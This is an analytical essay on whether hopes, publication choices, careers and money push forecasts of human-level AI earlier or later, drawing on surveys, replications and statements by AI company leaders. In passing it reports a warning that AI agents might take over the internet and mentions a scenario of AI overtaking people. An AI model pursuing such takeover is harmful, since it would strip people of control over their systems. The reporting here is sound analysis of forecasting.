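A person can support life extension research while expecting it to take centuries to succeed. The method is also in doubt. Many Labs 4, a replication project published in 2022, repeated a classic experiment in which Americans who had thought about death became more favourable to an author who praised their country. Seventeen laboratories tested 1,550 people and could not reproduce the effect, even when the original researchers advised them. The studies of progress and life extension used different measures, so this result doesn't refute them, but they are weak support for the Maes-Garreau law.

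### Preparing for disappointment

Wanting something can make people less hopeful about it if they fear being let down. Psychologists call this defensive pessimism, or bracing for loss. Krizan and Windschitl describe a study in which students short of money thought they were more likely than other students to receive an extra bill from their university. This pessimism tends to increase as the news gets closer.

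People have little to brace for when the predicted date for AI is several decades away, so this effect is probably weak in most of the older predictions. It could matter more for forecasts of AI by 2030, or for someone in their eighties who is counting on a treatment that may arrive too late.

Bracing for a bad event and seeking comfort have opposite effects on what people expect. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, the effect of comfort was stronger on average, even though the shock was only seconds away, but some people showed the opposite tendency. These differences were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.5 between people's biases in the two halves of the trials.

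### Replications

In *How Prevalent Is Wishful Thinking?*, Vosgerau (2010) argued that people mistake the excitement of having a stake in an event for a sign that the event is likely, which would make them overestimate the chances of both good and bad outcomes. De Molière and Harris tried to replicate this in 2016 and failed.

A newer theory, proposed by Melnikoff and Strohminger in 2024, has done better. In this theory, people treat the difference between how they expected to feel and how they do feel as evidence, so wishful changes of belief can follow the ordinary rules of probability. Borghi and Shankar (2025) reanalysed the data in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"* and found that the results of the first three experiments held up when they included people who had failed attention checks. Missing data and code prevented them from fully checking the last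 two.

The basic effect looks better established than these explanations of it. *Not by Desire Alone* argues that later demonstrations have eased the doubts Krizan and Windschitl raised in 2007, but that wishes are only part of the cause, because people also try to keep their beliefs consistent.

### How far this carries over to AI dates

Long-range AI forecasts leave a lot of room for wishful thinking. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people are less biased when they expect somebody to check their answers, and cite earlier work that found unrealistic optimism is most common when an outcome is distant, ambiguous and partly under a person's control. Football fans are biased even though they learn the result within days. Someone who predicted in 2005 that the Singularity would come in 2045 has to wait forty years, and even then people may disagree about whether it has happened.

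These experiments use events that participants can't influence, because wanting an outcome can otherwise make it more likely. A runner who badly wants to win, for example, will train harder. AI researchers who want AI soon, by contrast with the participants, can work to build it. Some of the link between their hopes and the dates they predict could therefore be justified, although one person's effort would rarely change the date by much.

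The size of the effect is also uncertain. As a rough guide, suppose that AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, and that a neutral forecaster gives it a 37% chance within 20 years. The median wait is then

20 × ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − 0.37) = 30 years.

The two darts teams differed by up to 10 percentage points. If a hopeful forecaster gave a 42% chance and a reluctant one gave 32%, their median waits would be about 25 and 36 years. A difference of 3 points, the smallest between the teams, would separate their dates by only about three years. The 2019 survey of AI researchers could easily have missed an effect that small.

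The true figure could be smaller, because the darts experiments produced some of the largest effects among the realistic tasks. It could also be larger, because survival matters more to people than a game of darts. Massey and colleagues argue that laboratory prizes are too small to produce wishes as strong as those people have in real life. But when Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from £0.10 to £5, people became more anxious but not clearly more biased, so higher stakes may not always produce larger errors.

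Experts may differ from the students, fans and online volunteers in these studies. Experts know more, and their colleagues can criticise careless arguments, so an unreasonable date should be harder for them to defend. But if Kunda is right, knowledge can also help people find good arguments for the answer they want.

Researchers could test this directly by asking AI experts to predict the date of a milestone they expect within about two years. Half of them, chosen at random, would win money for a favourite charity if the milestone came early, and the other half would win it if the milestone came late. If the first group predicted earlier dates, the difference would have to come from the stake. But a donation is a weak substitute for the hope of living forever, which experimenters can't assign at random.

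## Do the people who publish forecasts expect AI earlier than those who do not?

People who publish forecasts of human-level AI probably expect it somewhat earlier than similar people who don't, but the evidence is rough. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* puts the difference between public statements and surveys at less than a decade. It allows about two decades for the extra optimism of groups such as researchers who work specifically on general AI. Both gaps could arise without wishful thinking, because people who already expect AI soon may be more likely to enter the field and to speak up.

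### How honest forecasts can run early

Suppose ten people have thought carefully about AI and expect it in 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years. Their median forecast is 55 years. If only the four who expect it within 40 years publish, the median published forecast is 25 years. Selective publication alone would then lead anyone who reads only the published forecasts to think the group expects AI 30 years earlier than it does.

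The effect is smaller if people who expect AI later are merely less likely to publish. If three of the other six also publish, the median is 40 years, no matter which three they are.

Published forecasts also depend on which views people think are worth publishing. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests that people prefer to state beliefs they think others don't share, which favours both very near and very distant dates. If only people who expect AI in 10, 20, 90 and 100 years publish, the median is still 55 years. But the same page argues that an event ten years away worries people more than one a century away, so those who expect AI soon talk about it more, and publishers want their books more. Readers may add to this bias towards early dates. *Even after GPT-4*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people are more likely to repeat a shockingly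 early guess than one in the 2100s.

People who collect predictions can make this bias worse by leaving out sceptical answers. MIRI's original collection counted Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 as a prediction, but not Kapor's bet against it. It also included several estimates of 70 years from people who had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". It left out those who chose the other two answers, so the 70-year figure came largely from the wording of the question.

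AI Impacts tried to remove such entries, but it can't recover predictions that nobody wrote down. If ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century, the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may leave it out. If they do, someone collecting the predictions would find a median date of about 2025, although the median for all ten authors is 2050.

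### Optimists in the field

People tend to choose careers in which they expect progress. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers therefore expect AI earlier than a random group of people with the same knowledge of it would. The bias should be stronger among researchers working on general AI, since few people would spend a career on something they did not expect until 2200.

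The predictions that AI Impacts collected fit this account. The table gives the medians for those made since 2000. Each prediction is dated to the first year by which its author implied that AI was more likely than not.

| Group | Number of predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| General AI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

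With six people in a group, adding one or two more could move the median by decades. AI Impacts uses 2062 for "others" in a different comparison, perhaps because it adds three predictions from before 2000. It also did not check whether the general AI researchers had made their predictions earlier than their colleagues, which could explain part of the 18-year gap between the two groups.

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports a gap of about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups of researchers, and at least sixty years between the least optimistic. We would expect the gap to widen like this if people who think AI is far off rarely go into general AI research.

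A survey avoids some of these problems by asking everyone the same questions in the same year. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three conferences in 2018, two on AI or machine learning broadly and one on human-level AI. The conference attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast, and people at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates with less uncertainty. This is better evidence that the groups differ, but it doesn't show why they do.

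AI Impacts argues that if selection explains the difference, most of the error is in the optimists' average forecast, because there are fewer of them. Suppose that 1,000 equally well-informed people expect AI in 50 years on average. The 100 most optimistic, who expect it in 20 years on average, become general AI researchers, and the other 900 have an average of about 53 years. The researchers' average is 30 years earlier than the whole group's, while everyone else's is only about three years later.

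### The misread spreadsheet column

For several years, a published result seemed to show that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates for AI. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. They found that 34% of the experts and 39% of the non-experts had predicted AI in 16 to 25 years, and concluded that expertise showed no sign of adding anything.

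In 2016 Grace noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and one of these, "expert authority", marked exactly 62 predictions. The label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons for their date and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who argued for a date would not get the label. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

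The general AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter therefore counted as non-experts, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Five people who made more than one prediction were in both groups.

Mixing the groups like this makes them look alike even if they aren't. If a share *m* of the labels in each group is wrong, the difference between the two averages shrinks to

*observed difference = true difference × (1 − 2m)*.

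Grace judged about 10 of the 95 labels to be obviously doubtful and another 30 to be doubtful for other reasons. A true difference of ten years would appear as about eight if 10 labels were wrong, and as less than two if all 40 were wrong.

Grace did not repeat the test with everyone sorted correctly, but Armstrong recounted the predictions using AI Impacts' four groups. Among general AI researchers, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in this last group were more than 75 years ahead, compared with 8% of those by general AI researchers.

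Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". His percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so half of the others, the smallest group, would be four predictions. If those numbers are right, a difference this large between the two groups of researchers, in the same direction, would occur by chance about one time in nine. The correction removed the evidence that experts and non-experts agree, but the recount includes too few predictions to establish how much they differ.

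### Public statements and surveys

A more direct test of publication effects compares people who volunteer a date for AI with similar people who give one only when asked. Someone who writes a book about AI usually has a message, while a survey takes a few minutes to answer and is usually anonymous. AI Impacts matched seven surveys with public statements by the same kinds of people.

| Survey | Type of people | Median in statements | Median in survey | Survey later by |
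|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years |
| Kruel's interviews | General AI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 years |
| AGI-09 conference | General AI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years |
| Future of Humanity Institute | General AI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | within range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | within range |
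| AI@50 conference | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | within range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years |

The survey dates are from zero to about 20 years later than those in the statements, and AI Impacts settled on a rough difference of less than a decade. Even that estimate is uncertain, partly because Kruel's interviews appear in both sets of data and so are not an independent check. Two of the three ranges are also about thirty years wide, which could easily hide a difference of a decade. The largest gap depends on using 2062 for "others". With the 2101 in the earlier table, Bainbridge's survey would be 16 years earlier than the statements.

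Another problem could make any real gap between people who publish forecasts and those who do not look smaller than it is. Someone who expects AI by 2020 might say in an interview that it will exist in 2060, because the interviewer asked about that year. AI Impacts would record 2060, which makes the dates in public statements look later than the dates people actually expect.

An early survey also found less optimism than the field's founders are famous for. Open Philanthropy cites an account that John McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years. But AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, who were roughly divided between expecting human-level AI in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50.

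The median answer in the 1972 poll was 50 years, which Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes is longer than in almost every survey since. MIRI's collection had only 11 other predictions from before 1980, so the poll covered about six times as many people. The early field may look so optimistic partly because optimists were more likely to publish forecasts. We would need better data to show that this is the whole explanation, because the most optimistic statements came from the field's first years and researchers may have become more cautious by 1972. The poll also seems to have offered only about five possible answers, and nobody knows how its organisers chose the participants.

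### Who answers surveys

Surveys reduce the effect of who chooses to publish forecasts, but not the effect of who enters the field. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were of AI researchers, and around half of those were of general AI researchers. Later surveys sampled a wider range of people. Slate Star Codex praised the 2016 survey for not oversampling futurist conferences, which Müller and Bostrom's survey had done.

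People invited to take a survey can still decide whether to reply. In 2023 Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had answered their survey and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

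Most of these characteristics had no significant link with the predicted date. The exception was an undergraduate degree from Asia, which went with a forecast about 11 years earlier. About 39% of respondents who gave a date and a region had such a degree. If they were underrepresented as much as people living in Asia, their true share would be about 46%. Correcting for this would move the average forecast by

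(0.46 − 0.39) × 11 = 0.8 years,

so the survey's date would be slightly too late, the opposite of what we would expect if enthusiasts had rushed to reply.

This check covers only characteristics that the researchers could look up. Two professors of the same age, in the same country and with the same number of citations can disagree by a century about when AI will arrive, and we don't know whether the one who expects it sooner is more likely to reply. Only 15% of the people invited replied. If half of those who replied expected AI by a certain date, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The vague invitation and the payment make such extremes very unlikely.

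### Silence that makes forecasts late

Selection can also remove early dates, because people who expect AI very soon may keep quiet to avoid looking like cranks. Some researchers stopped making public predictions after the 1980s slump. Their silence skewed the published forecasts later if they still expected AI within twenty years but were afraid to say so, and earlier if the slump had convinced them that AI was a century away.

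Researchers were already reluctant to discuss the future before that slump. Powell (2023) describes a 1972 meeting at Lake Como where ten members of the field, including McCarthy, discussed the social effects of machine intelligence. They predicted risks but put off acting on them, and Powell thinks they were disingenuous in claiming that it was "too early" to speculate. The episode shows that a researcher's public caution may not reflect what they think, though it isn't evidence that they were hiding early dates, because the claim was about AI's effects on society.

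Collections of dates also leave out sceptics who say "never". Adding four such sceptics to the ten-person example would raise the median from 55 years to 75.

Sceptics outside the field may be more likely than other outsiders to write about AI, because they want to argue against it. AI Impacts' six "others" could include such sceptics. If so, the group's median of 2101 would be later than that of outsiders in general, and this selection would explain part of the gap between the group and AI researchers.

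### Whether insiders know more

The people closest to the work may expect AI earlier because they know something that others don't. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which compares five groups of forecasters, notes that leaders of AI companies have the best view of the next generation of systems, but also that only people optimistic about AI tend to become leaders of these companies.

Its comparison of two groups of skilled forecasters has the same problem. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group with a very good forecasting record and more interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. Samotsvety's members knew more about the subject, but they had also chosen to study it, perhaps because they already thought it important. ChatGPT also came out between the two forecasts, so the gap can't all be due to differences between the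 groups.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, compared its staff's views of AI with the public's in August 2026. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of 1,334 staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of 10,980 American adults. The two groups agreed much more closely about present AI, with about a quarter of each thinking that it could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional.

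TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* argues that if better access to AI explained the gap, the groups should also disagree about the present. This is reasonable but not decisive, because staff may know more about how quickly the next models are improving than about what current ones can do for scientists.

The survey also asked about eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of them by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Using AI may have taught people how capable it is, or people who expected a lot from it may have been the first to use it.

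Not everyone who knows the field gives an early date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that the institute recruited, rather than on forecasts that people had chosen to publish. It asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. If optimists had filled the field and made its forecasts earlier, we would expect the experts to give an earlier date than the superforecasters. But the experts included economists and policy researchers, who may not have chosen their careers because they expected AI soon.

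Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to separate knowledge from selection. They could ask students when they expect AI before the students choose a specialism, then ask again five years later. If those who went into general AI research had given earlier dates from the start, selection would explain the gap. If their dates had first matched everyone else's and moved earlier only afterwards, they probably learned something or picked up their new colleagues' views. Showing outsiders the insiders' evidence would help to tell these last two explanations apart, since the outsiders' dates should move towards the insiders' if the evidence caused the change.

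Following individuals would also show whether the average forecast moved because people changed their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) points out that an average can move simply because different people are forecasting. It therefore tracks named forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A change in who was forecasting can't explain either shift, though people who publish repeated forecasts are an unusual group.

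Measuring the effect of publication requires a different comparison. Researchers could survey everyone in a group that meets for some unrelated reason, get nearly all of them to answer, and ask when they expect AI and whether they have ever publicly predicted a date. The difference between the two groups' forecasts would show how far published forecasts misrepresent the profession's views.

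## Do careers, money and causes influence the dates people give?

People whose careers, companies or causes depend on AI often gain more from forecasting one date than another, but there is little direct evidence that they adjust their forecasts to match their interests. People with opposed interests now give similar early dates, and colleagues with the same employer can disagree widely. The clearest measurements of how incentives distort forecasts come from economics and finance rather than AI.

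### Twenty years and retirement

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the career explanation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he calls two decades "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change". *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes the passage at length. Bostrom argues that a date twenty years off is near enough to get attention, but far enough away that several breakthroughs nobody can yet describe might have happened by then. By contrast, a technology that will reshape the world within fifteen years probably already exists as a laboratory prototype. He adds that twenty years may be about as long as a typical forecaster has left to work, which would limit the damage to their reputation if a bold prediction fails.

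Only that last reason concerns the author's career. An honest forecaster who sees no prototype but can imagine the missing breakthroughs might also say twenty years.

Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert (34%) gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Since the labels came from a misread spreadsheet column, it makes more sense to combine the two groups, which gives 34 of 95, or 36%. Armstrong's later recount, published by Grace, also gives 36%, but for dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The cluster looks weaker in the recount because that range is about one and a half times as wide.

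The recount also fits poorly with the retirement explanation. AI researchers outside general AI have equally long careers and reputations that are just as easy to damage, yet they chose dates 10 to 25 years ahead half as often as general AI researchers did. There were so few predictions that some of this difference could be due to chance.

Armstrong's use of midpoints may have created part of the cluster, since he could have recorded a prediction of AI "within forty years" as a prediction of AI in twenty. Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 failed predictions had a similar spread of horizons to the rest. This similarity is weaker evidence against the other predictions than it seems, because a prediction can't fail until its date has passed, so very long horizons rarely appear among the failures.

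Age offers a better test. If everyone retired at 65 and predicted that AI would arrive just after that, a 30-year-old would predict it in about 35 years, a 45-year-old in about 20 and a 60-year-old in about 5. The horizon would shrink by a year for each year of age, as in the strong version of the Maes-Garreau law. AI Impacts found a near-zero correlation between age and horizon, which counts equally against the retirement idea and the strong Maes-Garreau law, though milder versions of both could still be true.

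This test can't rule out one form of the career explanation. If twenty years became customary because it suits the average author, and everyone else copied it, horizons would not depend on age. But the custom would not protect young authors from having to answer for their predictions. A 30-year-old who says "twenty years" will be 50 when the date arrives, with fifteen years of work left in which colleagues can bring it up.

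### Horizons after 2020

Many prominent forecasts now fall outside the twenty-year range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, gives central estimates in the 2030s for both prediction markets and models based on computing power. It also reports that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) compares two estimates that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave in 2026.

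| Forecaster | When they gave the forecast | Date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (survey) | 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| AI researchers (survey) | 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | 2031–2036 | 5–10 years |
| Hassabis | around the end of May 2026 | 2029–2031 | 3–5 years |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 24 years |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | 2047 | 21 years |

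The forecasts in the table concern different events, and the panel's definition is demanding. Even so, the old joke "always twenty years away" no longer describes the forecasts of AI company leaders. It doesn't describe those of the researchers either, whose horizon nearly halved in seven years. The panel still gives a horizon of a little over twenty years, and if that stays the same in 2036, the joke will still be partly true.

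Hassabis will be about 54 in 2030 and probably still working. A leader who gives such a date can't count on being retired when the forecast is tested. If a motive influences the date, it must be something other than avoiding accountability, and money is the obvious candidate.

### What a company gains and risks

How much investors will pay for a share of a company's future profits depends heavily on when they expect those profits. If they discount future profits by 10% a year, a dollar that arrives in five years is worth 62 cents now, while one that arrives in twenty years is worth 15 cents. A company that persuades investors that AI will pay off in five years rather than twenty could therefore raise about four times as much for the same profits. Early dates may also help it recruit people who want to be present when the technology arrives.

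The sums involved are very large. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. In late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a public company worth $1 trillion. Elon Musk's company SpaceX had already raised a record $75 billion from its own listing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

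Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that talk of AGI mainly serves people who want capital, public money and freedom from regulation. They open with the investor Masayoshi Son, who said at the January 2025 launch of Stargate, a huge data-centre programme, that AGI was coming "very, very soon". They also point out that definitions of AGI tend to suit whoever uses them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as a system that can make $100 billion in profit.

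But a company that believes its own early dates can also go bankrupt because of them. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and at that pace, meeting those commitments would take almost 25 years of revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slower growth than expected could leave the company unable to meet its debts, because many of its costs are fixed while customers pay for what they use.

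These commitments suggest that the company's leaders sincerely expect rapid progress. Sarma and colleagues treat investment as evidence about timing because it reflects informed bets by people who can lose money. This argument is stronger when a company buys computers than when it sells shares, and a large AI company does both. Once its leaders have signed the contracts, they would also find it expensive to announce that AI looks further away than they had thought.

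Early dates can frighten people whose goodwill a company needs. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious accident with anyone's AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's value depends on the spread of a technology that its own developers think could cause worldwide harm. A company in this position would like investors to expect advanced AI sooner than regulators do.

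Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus adjusts its tone for investors. He says it plays down the danger and presents Anthropic as a normal company, but also states that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The prospectus is evidence of what the company emphasizes to investors, but it is little evidence of when its leaders privately expect human-level AI, because lawyers write prospectuses with lawsuits in mind.

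### What the leaders have said

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer told Hassabis that Sam Altman of OpenAI wished everyone could agree that we had already passed AGI and were moving on to superintelligence. Hassabis objected to turning AGI into "a marketing term". He defined it as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. He thought such a system was five to ten years away. At Stanford around the end of May, he said AGI might arrive in 2030, give or take a year.

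The midpoint of Hassabis's estimate moved about three and a half years earlier in just over four months. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, sided with Hassabis's January estimate and predicted that AGI would not arrive this decade. Marcus doesn't say what he thinks caused the change, though he makes fun of it in his title.

The two ranges meet at 2031, so Hassabis may hardly have changed his mind. He could also have learned something from several months of new models. A wish to please investors doesn't explain the difference well, because he gave the later date at Davos, which is full of them. A recruiting motive fits better, because he gave the earlier date at Stanford, which is full of people DeepMind might want to hire, but two remarks aren't enough to show why his dates differed.

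As Altman's wish illustrates, people can also move a date by changing what it refers to. If "AGI" can mean a system that already exists, one that does most of the valuable work or one that earns $100 billion, the same person can honestly give different audiences different dates.

Musk's forecasts help test whether money explains early dates, because he was giving them before he started xAI. In July 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. He had helped found OpenAI but left its board in 2018, and he did not start xAI until 2023. In April 2024, a month before xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion, he predicted AI smarter than the smartest human within about two years. The need to raise money for xAI can't explain why he first expected AI early, though it might have encouraged him to keep saying so.

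Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in an October 2024 essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, although it could also take much longer. In September 2026, according to Boston 25 News, he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. He said this a month before the company filed to sell shares. The warning could worry investors, but it could also persuade them that the product is about to become very powerful. Critics and admirers can both fit it to their view of him, so it is poor evidence for either view.

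### Causes, critics and threatened jobs

Organisations that work on the dangers of AI also gain from early dates. A donor who expects human-level AI in 2030 has more reason to give this year than one who expects it in 2100, and a student choosing a career may reason the same way. Someone who sincerely fears a disaster wants other people to act quickly, so this interest can exist without greed.

Not all campaigners think early dates help their cause. In *Enough about AI timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that dates are a poor tool for persuading the public or elites, because they create panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence of danger. A campaigner who shares this view has no reason to exaggerate how near AI is, and might prefer not to name a year.

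Nolan describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it. The two sides want different AI policies, and Anthropic has a share price to protect, but prominent people on both sides expect very powerful AI soon. A financial interest therefore can't be the common cause of that belief, though each side could have its own reason to exaggerate.

Critics also have income and reputations to protect. Marcus's post ends by asking readers to subscribe, and Hanna and Bender recommend their own book, *The AI Con*. A writer who has built a readership on doubt could lose readers by announcing that AI is five years away. Academics who have called the technology a dead end could lose standing if they are wrong, as could an executive who has promised it by 2030. Hanna and Bender advise readers to ask which social or political problems someone who talks about AGI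 wants to hide. That is a fair question, and readers can ask a similar one about sceptics.

People who might lose their jobs have a reason to hope that AI is far off. If they comfort themselves as participants in some wishful thinking experiments did, they should expect AI to spare their own jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found something like this. Americans expected AI to destroy jobs, but workers didn't think their own would disappear. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, with the youngest adults the most pessimistic.

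A survey of about 9,700 users of Anthropic's Claude found a similar pattern, according to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could already do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Respondents also worried more about junior colleagues losing their jobs than about losing their own.

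These answers could come from wishful thinking or from knowledge. Experienced people usually do harder work, and may be right that AI can do less of it. Newcomers have just as much reason to reassure themselves, yet they worry more about losing their jobs. The answers may reflect a bias that would also lead people to give late dates for human-level AI, but none of these surveys asked for such a date, so they don't measure that bias.

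### The "timelines scam" dispute

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an essay that called short AI timelines (forecasts that AI will arrive soon) a scam. She argued that several pressures push forecasts towards early dates regardless of the evidence. She said companies profit from the impression that AGI is close, and cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected it within ten years. She also objected that some people who expected AI soon would not explain why in public, for fear of helping somebody build it, so outsiders could not check their reasoning.

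Some critics replied that the word "scam" confused fraud with bias, which a person can have without knowing it. Taylor answered that a system can mislead people whether or not anyone in it is consciously lying, and that unconscious bias often makes the system work better.

One critic raised a more serious objection, that somebody could write an equally convincing essay about pressures towards late dates. If a list of motives is just as easy to compile whether or not forecasts are biased, then finding one shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether they are biased.

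Taylor replied that she could not have written an equally good essay for the other side without lying. She compared herself to a lawyer in court, where each side presents its own case and some cases are stronger. But a single essay gives readers only one side, and several people in the discussion supplied some of the other side's arguments. Many AI researchers feared another collapse in funding, so they had good reason to sound cautious. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks had said publicly that AGI was a long way off. Universities and think tanks also stand to gain, because a technology with great benefits and great dangers creates demand for expert advice.

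One suggestion from the argument about secrecy is that researchers could publish a probability for each date and state roughly how much of it rests on reasons they won't share. For example, a researcher might believe that AI is near because two existing techniques would work well together, but not say so because someone might then combine them. Readers who didn't trust the researcher could discount the part of the probability that rests on undisclosed reasons.

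A critic also proposed asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying about timelines. Their answers would be better evidence than either list of motives, since they could show whether people in a particular workplace feel pressure to give earlier or later dates. I know of no published survey that includes this question.

In May 2023 Hinton left Google, saying that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. His earlier estimate was 30 to 50 years or more. If companies shorten their employees' forecasts, we would expect his estimate to have lengthened or stayed the same when he left.

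Six years after the essay, a participant who had expected the excitement to end in a crash said she had been far too pessimistic about the practical effects of AI. Whatever their incentives, the enthusiasts were right that most people underrated AI in 2019. Anyone who dismissed them because of their motives would have ended up further from the truth, though this doesn't show that the enthusiasts reasoned well.

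People later argued about whether forecasts of early dates spread more easily. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI overtakes people within a few years. It had its own website with animated graphics, and other people made videos about it. Critics said the public had come to think of 2027 as the safety community's forecast, when many of its members expected AI to overtake people later than that.

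Kokotajlo answered that he had honestly thought the date was that close when he wrote the forecast. A footnote on the front page disclosed that the authors' median dates were somewhat later than 2027, and within a few months his own had moved to the end of 2028. So we can't assume that the year in a famous forecast's title is its author's central estimate.

Defenders of giving early dates extra attention said that an early date calls for action now, while people who expect AI in 2045 have time to prepare. One critic accepted that this could justify the extra attention but doubted that it was why early dates spread. The critic argued that surprising predictions get repeated because they are surprising, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if this gave them exactly the attention they deserve. The critic suggested first removing the advantage that early dates get from being surprising,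 then deciding how much extra weight their urgency justifies.

Nobody in the discussion could say how large the advantage was. If the early dates turn out to be wrong, people who remember the failed forecast may ignore a better one.

### Groups with different stakes

Comparing how different groups answer the same question is more informative than listing their possible motives. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and American adults the same questions, and far more staff than members of the public expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. TecnoAndroid points out that Anthropic has a conflict of interest, because it sells AI in a market where a company's value depends largely on what people expect AI to do next.

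On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers expected 28%. The figure was 33% among Americans in computing, engineering and science, and 40% among those in these fields who regularly use AI. Similar work and regular use therefore account for about 12 percentage points of the 47-point gap between staff and American workers in general.

That leaves 35 points. Some of this could reflect the staff's stake in the company, but staff also have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release, as IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes. People who expect AI soon are also more likely to apply for a job there. The survey can't separate these explanations.

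Some of the staff's answers are hard to explain as salesmanship. American unemployment was 4.2% at the time of the survey, and most of the staff expected it to exceed 12% by 2030. Most American workers expected it to be no higher than about 8%. Predicting unemployment that high might impress investors, but it would probably not make the company popular.

The public's answers also changed quickly. NDTV reported that 44% of respondents to a second survey in September expected a Nobel-level discovery, five points more than in August. Each survey had more than 7,000 respondents, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the public's financial interest in AI can hardly have changed in a month.

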